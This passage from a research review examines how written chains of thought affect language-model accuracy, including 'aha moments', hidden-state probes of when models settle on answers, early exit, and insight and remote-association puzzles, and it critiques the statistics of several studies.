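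Kou and colleagues cut Qwen3-8B's reasoning traces at different points and made the model answer, to see where its reading of "some" changed. It chose "not all" 35.8% of the time with no trace, 52.0% after 128 tokens, and 1.1% at the end of the trace. The traces typically began with what the speaker meant and then turned to what the sentence strictly implies. In larger models, the rate often fell in the same way without rising first.

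Cutting the reasoning short and asking for an answer would be a valuable test on other tasks too, because it can show whether a model never had the right answer or had it and then reasoned its way to a wrong one. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) offers indirect evidence from questions about what other people believe. Longer deliberation on these questions was associated with failure, and limiting the number of thinking tokens helped.

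### Implicit associations

Reasoning can also override an unwanted association. Psychologists measure implicit bias by how quickly people pair words, such as male names with career words. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) used a version of this test for language models. The model assigns one of two labels, such as "Ben" or "Julia", to each word in a list. It scores 1 if it gives every career word to Ben and every family word to Julia, 0 if it splits them evenly, and −1 if it reverses the stereotype completely.

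Across 15 stereotypes, reasoning lowered the average score from 0.488 to 0.299. Nearly all of the drop came from two of the four model families. Claude Opus 4.1's score fell from 0.589 to 0.181. The score for OpenAI's models fell from 0.413 to 0.130, but this compares two different models, GPT-4.1 and o3. The scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 hardly changed.

Apsel and Jones reasoned that implicit bias, like knowledge of a grammar, comes from registering which things occur together. If writing suppresses such knowledge in general, it should also weaken associations unrelated to social groups. They tested this with words such as "cause", which people rate as neutral but which mostly appears near words for bad things, like "damage" or "illness". Reasoning did not weaken these associations. The drop in bias more likely occurs because a model that writes about the task recognizes a stereotype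 and responds as it was trained to for safety. This would also explain the differences between companies' models.

### A verbal rule, a distraction or more room for error

A chain of thought could lower accuracy in at least three ways. It might make the model keep following a rule once it has written the rule down. It might make the model less likely to use a pattern it had already detected in a single forward pass. Or each added sentence might be another chance to make a mistake.

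The vehicle task gives the clearest evidence for commitment to a verbal rule. With a chain, GPT-4o leveled off at eight correct vehicles out of ten, exactly the number that follow the climate rule. Accumulating mistakes would not explain a plateau at that number. When Liu and colleagues told the model to concentrate on license plates and check for earlier matches, it classified every vehicle correctly on the second pass in all 15 trials, just as it did without a chain. It was still writing steps, so the earlier errors came from following the wrong rule, not from writing alone.

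Commitment does the most harm when the right rule is hard to express. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026), one model labeled texts according to a concept, and a second model wrote instructions to reproduce the labels. Among 1,200 concepts, patterns such as a joke that ends in surprise were easy to convey, while others, such as "comic voice", would probably be impossible to convey even between much larger models. The experiment shows that a model may apply a distinction that it can't convey in words, although it doesn't involve chains of thought.

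Zheng and colleagues tested the effect of distraction separately by having models write irrelevant text between the examples and the answer. The models recited one to eight of Shakespeare's sonnets or counted down from a number between 50 and 400. Their accuracy generally fell as they wrote more. Rows of dots, by contrast, helped larger models with arithmetic. The difference may be that here the model has to compare the new case with examples that the added text pushes further away. In a second experiment, the researchers moved the model's own reasoning in front of the examples, so that nothing separated the examples from the answer, and accuracy rose substantially.

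But distance explains only part of the loss. On two of the datasets, models did better after writing useless text than after writing their reasoning, even when the useless text was longer. Reasoning placed before the examples still gave worse results than no reasoning. The content of the reasoning must therefore also have lowered accuracy. In separate tests by Zheng and colleagues, models were worse at stating the rule than at applying a rule they were given.

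Even when models write out their reasoning, they still infer answers directly to some extent. On one dataset of invented words, models using a chain of thought answered 16.7% of cases correctly, but they both stated the right rule and applied it correctly in only 5.3%. Many of the correct answers apparently came from a pattern the models had picked up but not stated, even though the explanation they wrote before the answer was wrong.

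The evidence for accumulating mistakes comes mainly from long traces. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that accuracy typically rises with the length of the reasoning up to a point and then falls. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) says that Wu and colleagues attribute the fall to errors at each step, but it argues that the cause is the model's limited capacity for attention. Either explanation could well be true of traces of many thousands of tokens.

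Neither explanation fits the shorter cases well. GPT-4o's chains in the grammar task had at most 1,000 tokens, and the accuracy loss was about the same whether the model always chose the most probable token or sampled with some randomness, so random sampling wasn't responsible. Random mistakes on a yes-or-no question should also push the answers toward an even split, but Qwen3-8B's rate of reading "some" in its everyday sense fell from 52.0% to 1.1%, a systematic shift toward the other reading.

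### Choosing when to write

GPT-4o can judge whether strings fit an artificial grammar, since it scores 87.5% when it answers without writing out its reasoning. As the theory of written steps implies, the option to write a chain doesn't remove this ability, so a model that can skip the chain is restricted only if it fails to skip it when it should.

Models don't yet seem good at choosing when to write out their reasoning. Liu and colleagues couldn't turn off reasoning in o1-preview, for example, and other models keep reasoning after the user has turned it off. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) tested six models with their reasoning modes disabled and found that they still wrote explicit inferences before answering, least often on yes-or-no questions and most often on open-ended ones. An ordinary request to think step by step increased this further. These inferences are useful when a question needs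 working out, but they can make comparisons between reasoning on and off understate the effect of written reasoning.

A rule outside the model can also decide when to stop the reasoning. For questions about what a speaker meant by "some" or "or", Kou and colleagues took the model's answer after the first 128 tokens of its trace and ignored the rest. On one set of these questions, this raised the share of answers in which Qwen3-8B chose the everyday reading from 1.2% to 20.5%. But the rule relied on the prompt's wording to identify the type of question, so the model itself did not learn when to stop.

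Omitting written reasoning also helps only while a model's direct answers differ from its reasoned ones. Kou and colleagues followed OLMo-3, an open model with published training stages, and measured how often its direct answers took "some" to mean "not all" rather than reading it literally. The rate was 75.6% for the original model, 39.7% after training on reasoning traces, and 32.1% after the final reinforcement learning. By then its direct answers were so literal that writing out reasoning lowered the rate by only another 2.6 points. Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone, without the traces, left the direct-answer rate at 78.2%, and one model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces became less literal, so the effect depends on how a model is trained.

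## Sudden changes of answer or approach during reasoning

In 2025, DeepSeek reported an "aha moment" in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model it had trained by reinforcement learning without first giving it worked solutions to imitate. Partway through a chain of thought, the model wrote something like "Wait... let's re-evaluate" and switched to an approach that worked. This suggested that rewarding correct answers was enough to teach a model to detect and replace a failing approach.

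Models can write such phrases without that training, however. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports that small open models put through the same kind of reinforcement learning changed approach with such phrases from the start, and did not do so more often as training went on. These models had already learned to follow instructions, so the result doesn't directly show what a base model, which has only learned to predict text, would write. But base models learn from text in which people often stop and start again, so they probably write such phrases too.

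A jump in a trace can be a change of strategy visible in the text. It can also be a change in the answer the model would give if it had to stop, which researchers find by reading hidden states or by cutting the trace short and prompting for an answer. Or it can be a change in the model's chance of finishing correctly, which researchers estimate by sampling many continuations from the same point. These changes can happen separately, since a model can switch approaches in the text without changing the answer it would give, or take the decisive step in a sentence that looks routine.

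### One million traces

*The Illusion of Insight* mainly studied a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on the 500 math problems of the MATH-500 benchmark, 130 cryptic crossword clues, and 500 Rush Hour puzzles, in which the player slides vehicles around a crowded grid until one car can leave. The researchers tested 20 checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at successive stages of training. They ran each checkpoint at four temperatures, settings that control how randomly the model picks tokens, with eight attempts per problem. Including math traces from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, the study collected more than a million reasoning traces.

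A trace counted as having a reasoning shift if it contained a phrase of reconsideration from a long list, such as "wait", "scratch that" or "dead end", and GPT-4o then judged that the model had materially revised its plan. The model might, for example, have replaced its method or rejected an earlier candidate answer. Only 6.31% of the traces met both criteria.

The formal definition of an "aha moment" is stricter. It applies to one problem at one checkpoint and has three conditions:

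1. All earlier checkpoints consistently failed on the problem.
2. Earlier checkpoints rarely or never shifted while working on it.
3. At this checkpoint, attempts with a shift are right more often than attempts overall, so that P(correct | shift) − P(correct) > δ.

The default threshold for each condition is 1/8. With eight attempts per checkpoint, no earlier checkpoint may have solved the problem or shifted even once. If four of the eight attempts at the current checkpoint shift and succeed, while the other four do neither, the difference is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, well above the threshold. Such cases were very rare, with the formal detector flagging 1.79% of samples pooled over all tasks.

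The definition partly explains this rarity. The second condition makes sense for finding a new ability that appears during training, but it excludes any model that regularly changes its approach to a problem. It would also exclude a person who often had insights. The third condition compares different attempts, so it doesn't test whether a particular attempt was more likely to succeed after the shift than before.

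For the broader category of reasoning shifts, the researchers compared accuracy with and without one:

| Model and task | Traces with a shift | Accuracy without a shift | Accuracy with a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 2.7% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
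| Llama 3.1-8B, mathematics | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% |
| GPT-4o, mathematics | 2.5% | 65.8% | 33.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1, mathematics | 5.0% | 54.3% | 20.4% |

In mathematics, every model was much less accurate in traces with a shift. Shifts did not become helpful later in training and were not reliably helpful at any temperature. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro conclude from this that shifts are a symptom of unstable inference, not a way for models to correct themselves.

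### Problems with the averages

Their headline comparison for Qwen2.5-1.5B pools the three tasks. Traces with a shift were correct 2.57% of the time, and traces without one 16.44%. But about 83% of the shifts came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved with or without a shift. Without Rush Hour, the figures would be roughly 15% and 28%. The gap would still be large, but traces without a shift would be about twice as accurate rather than six times.

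Some of the figures also conflict. In crosswords, traces with a shift were 10.5 points more accurate according to one table and 6.2 points less accurate according to another, although both tables cover 83,200 traces. DeepSeek-R1 shifted in at most 0.25% of its math traces according to the main text, but in 4.70% to 5.17% according to the appendix. Both results are weak evidence until someone resolves these differences.

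The math results for the smaller models are more solid, but much of the gap reflects the difficulty of the problems. Comparing traces for the same problem shrinks the gap from 18 points to about 8 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, and from 38 points to about 8 for Qwen2.5-7B. The remaining gap doesn't show that shifts do harm, because a model is more likely to change its approach when the first one is going badly. This is also why traces with a high Failed-Step Fraction are less often correct.

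The math prompt limited the whole output to 750 tokens, which left little room for a model that abandoned its approach halfway to complete another. Reasoning models can write tens of thousands of tokens on a hard problem. Not all the shifts were spontaneous, because the crossword prompt told the model to write "Wait, we need to reconsider" whenever a check failed. The instructions to GPT-4o also described shifts as rare and asked it to be conservative, which may have lowered the count.

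The detector also misses any change of approach that the model doesn't announce, as d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro acknowledge. They had people read 100 math traces that contained none of the listed phrases, and the readers found no shifts. This is some evidence that the list misses few visible changes of method, at least for this model. Reading the traces can't reveal changes in the hidden states that never reach the text.

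### A forced second attempt

The researchers also prompted the model to reconsider each answer by querying it again with an added sentence that began "Wait, we need to reconsider". On MATH-500, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B rose 8.41 points, from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second attempt corrected 50,574 wrong answers and made 23,500 right ones wrong. Accuracy rose only 0.45 points on crosswords and 0.01 on Rush Hour.

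The second attempt helped most when the model had been uncertain the first time. They measured uncertainty by the entropy of the next-token probabilities,

H = −Σ p(v) · log p(v)

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Entropy is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it. In a follow-up on math problems, a rise of one standard deviation in average entropy multiplied the odds of a correct second answer by 2.2 to 2.5, depending on the wording of the added sentence. The model's own shifts did not become reliably helpful when entropy was high.

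The abstract's claim that triggered reconsideration "reliably improves accuracy" is too strong. Qwen2.5-7B gained 5.97 points on a smaller set of traces, but Llama 3.1-8B lost 4.19. All three wordings in the follow-up told the model that its reasoning was or might be wrong. A neutral request to continue would have shown whether the gain came from reconsidering or from a second try.

Still, the gain shows that the small Qwen model could solve many of the problems it had failed. It lacked a reliable way to detect when to try again.

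### When the answer becomes readable

The text of a reasoning trace may not show whether the model's favored answer has changed. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tracked the favored answer through the traces of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on multiple-choice questions. They trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the model's final answer from its hidden states. They also cut traces at various points and made the model answer immediately. Finally, they gave the text up to each point to another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked whether the text had indicated a final answer yet.

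On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU exam benchmark, the probe could usually predict the final answer near the start of the trace, long before Gemini could find an answer in the text. On a question about "New World Order", the probe gave one option more than 90% confidence from the first step. DeepSeek-R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times, and the probe's confidence did not change.

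On the harder questions of GPQA Diamond, all the methods started near chance and improved together over the trace. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the rates at which the probe's accuracy and Gemini's rose over the trace. For DeepSeek-R1, this difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. The gap between benchmarks was smaller for GPT-OSS-120B, which had differences of 0.435 and 0.227. On the same MMLU-Redux questions, smaller models settled on their answers later than the full DeepSeek-R1 did, presumably because they could answer fewer of them without reasoning.

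The researchers then had Gemini mark three kinds of inflection point in the text: backtracking, reconsiderations and sudden realizations. They compared DeepSeek-R1's MMLU-Redux responses in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout with all its other responses:

| Inflection points per 100 steps | Confident throughout | Other responses |
|---|---|---|
| Reconsiderations | 1.5 | 3.3 |
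| Realizations | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Backtracking | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| All | 2.0 | 4.5 |

In the table, inflection points were a little over twice as common in the less confident responses as in the confident ones, which still had two per 100 steps. This doesn't support the abstract's claim that inflection points occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large belief shifts. The less confident group also includes responses whose confidence only dipped below 90%, which need not involve a large shift.

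In some cases the text and the hidden states do change together. One question asked what a line of code would output in Python 3. DeepSeek-R1 first applied the rules of Python 2, and the probe's confidence in the corresponding answer rose to 90%. At step 38 the model identified the difference between the versions, and both its text and the probe's prediction switched to another answer.

Such cases don't form a regular pattern. The researchers looked for changes of at least 20 percentage points in the probe's leading answer and checked whether an inflection point followed within ten steps. For DeepSeek-R1, reconsiderations were twice as common after such a change as elsewhere on MMLU-Redux, but not on GPQA Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B, the inflection points tended to come before the change in the hidden states. The results also varied with the window and the threshold, so the study doesn't establish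 whether the words follow the change or help cause it.

### The commitment boundary

How abruptly does a model settle on an answer? For *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut traces after every sentence, made the model answer, and recorded the probability p_i of the answer it favored after sentence i. The change that the sentence brings is

Δ_i = p_i − p_{i−1}

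and the sentence with the largest Δ_i is the commitment boundary. They studied three open reasoning models of 14 to 26 billion parameters on mathematics, logic puzzles and science questions.

In 3,119 math traces from GPT-OSS-20B, the largest rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Confidence was mostly near either its starting level or its final level. The boundary between these levels usually came well before the end of the trace. Google's Gemma 4 model often reached it after 13% to 23% of the tokens, while GPT-OSS-20B reached it after 43% to 68%.

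Any series of numbers has a largest increase, so finding a boundary in every trace means little by itself. Scalena and colleagues also dropped traces in which the model could answer correctly without a chain of thought or gained less than 0.5 in confidence by writing one, so every remaining trace had to contain a substantial rise in confidence. The sharpness of the rise is still a finding about these traces, because the rise could have been spread over dozens of sentences and usually wasn't.

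In some traces, the model reached other answers with fair confidence before the boundary and later dropped them. These traces were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer (688 tokens versus 306). Separate attempts at the same problem also tended to go through the same intermediate answers. The text before the boundary therefore did more than delay an answer the model already had.

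To test the text after the boundary, the researchers changed some of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's traces by up to 5 in either direction. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when they cut the trace at the boundary and altered 20% of the numbers before it, and in 95% when they left that part intact and altered 20% of the numbers after it. When they altered half the numbers instead, the model kept its answer in 27% and 72% of runs, respectively.

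Scalena and colleagues call the reasoning after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning it has little or no effect on the answer. This seems right for light changes, but altering half of the later numbers changed the answer in 28% of runs, so the model still uses that text, and errors in it can lead to a wrong answer. Scalena and colleagues also caution that asking a model for an answer may make it commit to one when it would otherwise have kept reasoning.

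### Stopping early

If the text after the boundary adds little, a program could monitor the hidden states and stop the model once it has settled on an answer, which researchers call early exit. When Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 at 95% confidence on MMLU-Redux, it used 68% fewer tokens and kept 97% of its accuracy. On GPQA Diamond, an 80% threshold halved the number of tokens and also kept 97% of the accuracy.

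Scalena and colleagues used a probe that predicts whether GPT-OSS-20B has settled on an answer to decide when to stop its reasoning. On MATH-500, this could save 39% of the model's tokens while keeping 89% of its accuracy. Requiring several consecutive predictions that the model had settled could save 26% while keeping 98%. The lost accuracy means that some of the skipped text would have led to a correct answer, either because the model had not yet settled or because it would have revised its answer later.

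Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, used a similar signal in training. They gave a model no reward for traces in which a probe detected much text after the correct answer was already available. On a programming benchmark, this reduced the share of traces that the probe flagged from 26.7% to 7.6%. A simple length penalty made the traces shorter but raised the share to 37.4%. On the final test, however, the model trained with the probe solved 18.3% of the problems and the ordinary one 21.4%. The difference is four problems out of 131, so it could easily be chance.

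### A boundary without an insight

A sharp boundary can appear in the most routine calculation. Suppose a model has to work out 17 × 24 + 3 × 46, and researchers measure both the answer it would give at each point and its chance of finishing correctly if it may continue. With invented but plausible figures, the result might look like this:

| Latest sentence | Favored answer if stopped | Probability of that answer | Chance of finishing correctly |
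|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing written) | 536 | 0.12 | 0.99 |
| I need two products and their sum. | 536 | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| 17 × 24 = 408. | 548 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| 3 × 46 = 138. | 546 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 408 + 138 = 546. | 546 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Wait, let me check 17 × 24. | 546 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 340 + 68 = 408, so that was right. | 546 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The boundary is at "3 × 46 = 138", where the probability rises by 0.71, ten times the next largest rise. The model can then answer before it writes the sum, because it can add two numbers in a forward pass. Its approach to the problem has not changed; it needed both products, and one alone was little help in guessing the total. The "wait" near the end also makes no difference.

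The last column stays flat because the model can do such sums reliably. It was nearly certain to succeed before it wrote anything, even though it could not yet state the answer. The same thing happens in longer stepwise calculations. The answer becomes readable abruptly once the last missing piece is available, so an abrupt change of answer is compatible with purely stepwise computation.

Conversely, a real insight may hardly affect the readable answer. A model might find a new way to set up a problem that still needs a page of calculation. If researchers cut the trace right after the new idea, the model would still have to guess, even though its chance of finishing correctly if allowed to continue might have gone from 10% to 90%. Researchers looking for insights therefore need that last column.

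### Jumps in the chance of success

Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, measured this quantity directly. They define the potential of a partial trace c for a question x as

pot(c; x) = P(correct final answer | x, c)

and estimate it from 128 continuations. Du and colleagues measured steps in nearly the same way, but asked whether the model would reach its original answer again, right or wrong.

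Bachmann and colleagues studied correct traces on problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition that the model sometimes failed. They divided each trace into 20 parts and looked for four patterns. An "insight" is a rise in potential of more than 40 percentage points from one part to the next, except at the very end. A "tangent" is a fall of at least 30 points, possibly over several parts. A trace counts as a late guess if its potential is still below 5% just before the end. It counts as rising steadily if its potential never drops by more than 10 points between neighboring parts.

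| Model | Steady rise | Insight | Late guess | Tangent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45% | 40% | 20% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42% | 62% | 14% | 9.5% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 15% | 46% | 6% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 17% | 37% | 5% | 40% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (reasoning model) | 15% | 55% | 10% | 41% |
| Qwen3-32B (reasoning model) | 36% | 36% | 0% | 18% |

Large jumps were common on these problems, and much more common than the shifts that d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro detected. With 128 continuations, chance alone would almost never produce a change of 40 points. On the easier problems of MATH-500, only 19% to 30% of traces contained such a jump.

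The table's label "insight" is misleading, though, because the threshold counts every large rise in potential, whatever its cause. When the researchers read individual traces, they distinguished insights, which complete a conceptually difficult step, from "reasoning jumps", which look trivial to a person. A trace about the dimensions of a box contained both. Qwen2.5-7B first tried a standard inequality that gave too weak a bound, and its potential fell sharply. The potential recovered when the model found that two sides of the box must be equal, and rose again when it found the root of a cubic equation. The last large rise was a reasoning jump, which came from simple arithmetic that the model often got wrong.

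In another problem, a woman walks the same distance at different speeds and stops for coffee. A small Qwen model set up the two equations and solved them for her speed, which raised the potential only a little. Substituting the speed to find the length of the coffee stop raised it far more, though a person would find the first part harder. In a third trace, the potential rose sharply at the word "corresponding", perhaps because the word led the model to write down concrete values when it might otherwise have continued with unnecessary calculations.

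Luck can also cause a jump. If a model picks one of three methods at random and only one works, its potential rises from about 33% to nearly 100% once it has written down the right one. The researchers kept only traces that ended correctly, so they selected for lucky choices like this. The late guesses are an extreme case. In one, the model gave the right answer after a long argument that didn't lead to it, and wrote that its reasoning did not support the answer.

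Each of the 20 parts can also be long enough to contain a whole argument, since a trace of 10,000 tokens has 500 tokens per part. A jump between two parts therefore shows that the difficulty was concentrated in a small share of the trace, but not that the model overcame it in a single sentence.

### What a stronger model's trace provides

If a few steps contain most of the difficulty, a weaker model should benefit from getting those steps ready-made. Bachmann and colleagues illustrate the idea with the identity

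n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3) + 1 = (n² + 3n + 1)²

Finding the square root of 28 × 29 × 30 × 31 + 1 directly requires a long multiplication. Someone who knows the identity n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3) + 1 = (n² + 3n + 1)² can quickly get 784 + 84 + 1 = 869.

In one experiment, Qwen3-0.6B was given the beginnings of stronger models' reasoning traces for AIME 2025 problems and had to finish them. As little as 20% of a trace significantly improved its results, including on problems it had previously failed. It improved most with traces from Qwen3-32B, a larger model of the same family, but traces from GPT-OSS-20B also helped, despite their quite different style. Qwen2.5 models also improved when given the beginnings of tidy solutions by a much larger Qwen3 model.

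The first 20% of GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning probably did not already contain the answer, because Scalena and colleagues found that the model usually reached its commitment boundary after 43% or more of the tokens. The small model probably received a good start and some intermediate results. It could finish the problem from there but would not reliably have found that start itself.

So finding an approach and carrying it out are partly separate abilities in these models. The experiment doesn't show how the stronger model found the approach, because the weaker model would have benefited whether the stronger one recalled a standard method, tried several, or represented the problem in a new way.

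### How far the findings agree

The frequencies conflict less than they seem to, because the studies count different things. *The Illusion of Insight* counts traces that contain both a phrase and a material revision, while *Reasoning Theater* counts steps that contain any reconsideration. At 4.5 inflection points per 100 steps, a 50-step trace contains about two on average. DeepSeek-R1 can therefore write "wait" in many traces and still change its plan in few of them, especially if the output has to be short.

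A model's chance of success can also jump sharply during reasoning even if it rarely changes strategy and usually fails when it does. Several of the jumps that Bachmann and colleagues describe came while the model was following its existing approach, when it completed a calculation it often got wrong or noticed a useful symmetry. The detector in *The Illusion of Insight* would have missed these steps unless the trace had contained an explicit correction. A change of strategy also often follows a failed attempt, so the model's chance of solving that problem may be below average even if changing strategy was the right decision.

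Studies disagree about what determines when a model settles on an answer. Boppana and colleagues found that question difficulty mattered most, while Scalena and colleagues found that model family mattered more. The results differ partly because Scalena and colleagues removed the traces in which the model could answer correctly without writing any reasoning, which are exactly the ones where Boppana and colleagues found the answer readable from the beginning.

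The two studies' accounts of what "wait" means also differ mainly in emphasis. Boppana and colleagues treat inflection points as mostly genuine, while Scalena and colleagues found many sentences after the boundary that rechecked the answer without changing it. Both can be right if inflection points are only about twice as common when the model is less confident. The word is weak evidence that the model is uncertain, and even weaker evidence that it is about to change its answer.

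None of these studies systematically measured the potential just before and just after each change of strategy, although Bachmann and colleagues' method would allow it. Comparing these measurements within the same trace would remove the effect of difficulty that distorts the averages in *The Illusion of Insight*. It would also distinguish changes that rescue a failing attempt from those that merely follow a failure. In Du and colleagues' geometry problem, a single reconsideration greatly raised the chance of a correct answer, but the model corrected an error within its existing approach without needing a new one.

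## Tests of insight and remote association

In the geometry problem, the model repaired its approach without replacing it. To test whether models can replace an approach, researchers have given them puzzles that people tend to solve by insight. Psychologists have used such puzzles for decades, and their main difficulty has been distinguishing insight from an ordinary solution that came quickly.

### Warmth ratings

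Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987), in *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*, asked people to mark how close they felt to a solution every 15 seconds, on a line that ran from "cold" to "hot". In the main experiment, students worked on school algebra and classic insight puzzles, with four minutes for each problem. One puzzle was to work out how a gardener can plant four trees so that each is the same distance from all the others.

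In the last minute before a correct answer, the ratings climbed gradually for algebra problems but hardly rose for insight puzzles until the answer came. This difference was only a tendency. When a solved algebra problem was compared with a solved insight puzzle, the algebra problem had the more gradual rise about two times out of three, which corresponds to the average correlation of 0.35 between a problem being algebra and having a gradual rise.

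The students also couldn't tell which insight puzzles they would solve. Their rankings of the problems from most to least solvable predicted their results on algebra problems (a correlation of 0.40) but not on the insight puzzles (0.08). They expected to solve 59% of the insight puzzles but solved 34%.

Metcalfe and Wiebe conceded that they had no clear criterion for choosing insight problems, and proposed defining them by the warmth ratings. A problem counts as an insight problem for a person if that person's rating jumps in a single step, so the same puzzle can be routine for someone who knows the trick.

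Warmth is the solver's own sense of progress, so an abrupt change in a model's readable answer does not by itself meet this definition. A person working out 17 × 24 + 3 × 46 would probably feel steady progress, even though the model's answer changes abruptly.

### Impasse and a changed representation

Warmth ratings describe how insight feels, but not what produces it. The best-known explanation is from the psychologist Stellan Ohlsson, who proposed in 1992 that the solver first represents the problem in a way that excludes the solution. Working within that representation leads to an impasse, which ends only when the representation changes. *The Metacognitive Bottleneck* (Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) bases a test of language models on this explanation.

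One such change is constraint relaxation, or dropping an assumption that the problem never stated. Most people imagine the gardener's four trees on level ground, where at most three points can all be equally far apart. The solution is to plant three trees in a triangle and the fourth on a hill in the middle. Another is chunk decomposition, or breaking a familiar unit into parts. Some Japanese riddles, for example, require the solver to take a written character apart.

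The theory explains the warmth ratings, since nothing the gardener tries on level ground brings a solution closer, and little work remains once the gardener thinks of the hill. It is also easier to apply to a model, because it concerns how the solver represents the problem, not how the solver feels.

### Cottage, swiss, cake

In the Remote Associates Test, which psychologists have used since the 1960s, the test-taker sees three words and has to find a fourth that goes with each of them. Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) give the example of "cottage", "swiss" and "cake" in *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* The answer is "cheese", as in cottage cheese, Swiss cheese and cheesecake.

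One person might picture a small house in the Alps, think of "chalet", see that it doesn't go with "cake", and get stuck until they think of food instead of houses. Another might list words that follow "cottage", such as "industry", "garden", "pie" and "cheese", and check each against "Swiss" and "cake". Only the first person changed how they represented the problem, but both answer "cheese".

A language model might do neither. In a single forward pass, attention can combine the associations of all three words, which may make "cheese" the most probable token. This computation would be parallel, but the model would have had no earlier interpretation of the problem to give up.

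Schapiro and colleagues also found that models that scored higher on a 30-item version of the test tended to do better at creative writing, but the relationship was no longer significant once they controlled for general capability. They conclude that the test effectively measures general capability in language models. A high score is therefore weak evidence of a special talent for insight.

### Scores with and without reasoning

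*CRESOWLVE* (Ismayilzada, Cuomao and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison of the same model with and without reasoning. Its benchmark has 2,061 questions from *What? Where? When?*, a Russian quiz show in which teams of six have 60 seconds to agree on an answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered 21.0% of the English versions correctly with reasoning turned off and 53.5% with a medium amount of reasoning. In Russian, its score rose from 26.5% to 68.2%.

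One question is about which two pieces are missing from a gift that French craftsmen made for Thomas Jefferson from African materials. Someone may have removed them to avoid embarrassing the representative of a young republic. The missing pieces are the two kings, but to work this out, a model must realize that the gift was a chess set. One model incorrectly suggested chains and shackles.

Another language model, GPT-4o, judged the answers. With answers scored by exact wording instead, GPT-5.4's English score still nearly doubled, from 9.4% to 17.8%. Not all the other models show such a gain. The reasoning and ordinary versions of Qwen3-235B both scored 20.8% in English. However, Ismayilzada and colleagues prompted the ordinary version, like the other models they label "non-thinking", to write a chain of thought, so these results compare two kinds of written reasoning.

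They did not test people. They note that expert teams had answered every question correctly at least once, but this is little evidence of how an average person, or even an average team, would score.

The Japanese riddles do have a human baseline. A familiar riddle of this type asks which *pan* nobody can eat. *Pan* is Japanese for bread, and the answer is *furaipan*, a frying pan. Mizumoto and colleagues collected 201 children's riddles and gave them to 38 models released between 2023 and 2025, without web access or examples. These are the average scores on the 120 riddles that people also attempted:

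| Solvers | Average score |
|---|---|
| Models without a reasoning mode | 7.6% |
| Reasoning models | 17.6% |
| 126 people | 52.9% |

The researchers singled out only GPT-5, the newest model tested, as reaching the human range, which they put at 46.6% to 59.2%. Few people scored near the human average, because scores clustered at 0 and at 20 out of 20. Because the table compares different models, something other than written reasoning may explain part of the gap between the first two rows.

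Reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score on these puzzles considerably. Some psychologists have claimed that thinking aloud interferes with insight, and if writing out steps had the same effect, the score should have fallen. The result is evidence against a general conflict between written steps and puzzles of this kind, but the model may have improved either by reinterpreting the questions or just by considering more candidate answers.

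### Giving up the first reading

A photograph suggests a literal reading more strongly than a word does. Yang, Jangra and Muresan (2026), in *CREATE*, built 155 remote-associates puzzles from photographs. One shows a grasshopper, a sidecar and a screwdriver, which are also the names of three cocktails. The solver has to name each object and then find another meaning of its name. Twenty-five people attempted 16 puzzles each from a set of 80. These are some of the scores on that set:

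| Solver | Photographs | Photographs, with a prompt to name each one first | Words only |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, first attempt | 16.5% | – | – |
| People, up to three attempts | 22.8% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32.5% | 43.8% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.5% | 28.8% | 73.8% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12.5% | 3.8% | 56.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.0% | 0.0% | 60.0% |

Each model had one attempt, so the first row gives the fairer comparison with people. Claude Opus 5.5 scored about twice as high as people, while the other ten models scored below them. The researchers call the prompt in the third column "stepwise", but only the instructions differ, so the results don't show how reasoning compares with direct answering.

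All eleven models scored at least 30 percentage points higher when they received words instead of photographs. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models' main weakness is getting from an image to the intended concept, not finding the association. That can't be the whole explanation, because in the 146 runs where a model correctly named all three objects in its response, it found the link only 26% of the time. When the models received the same words as text, they found it 53% of the time.

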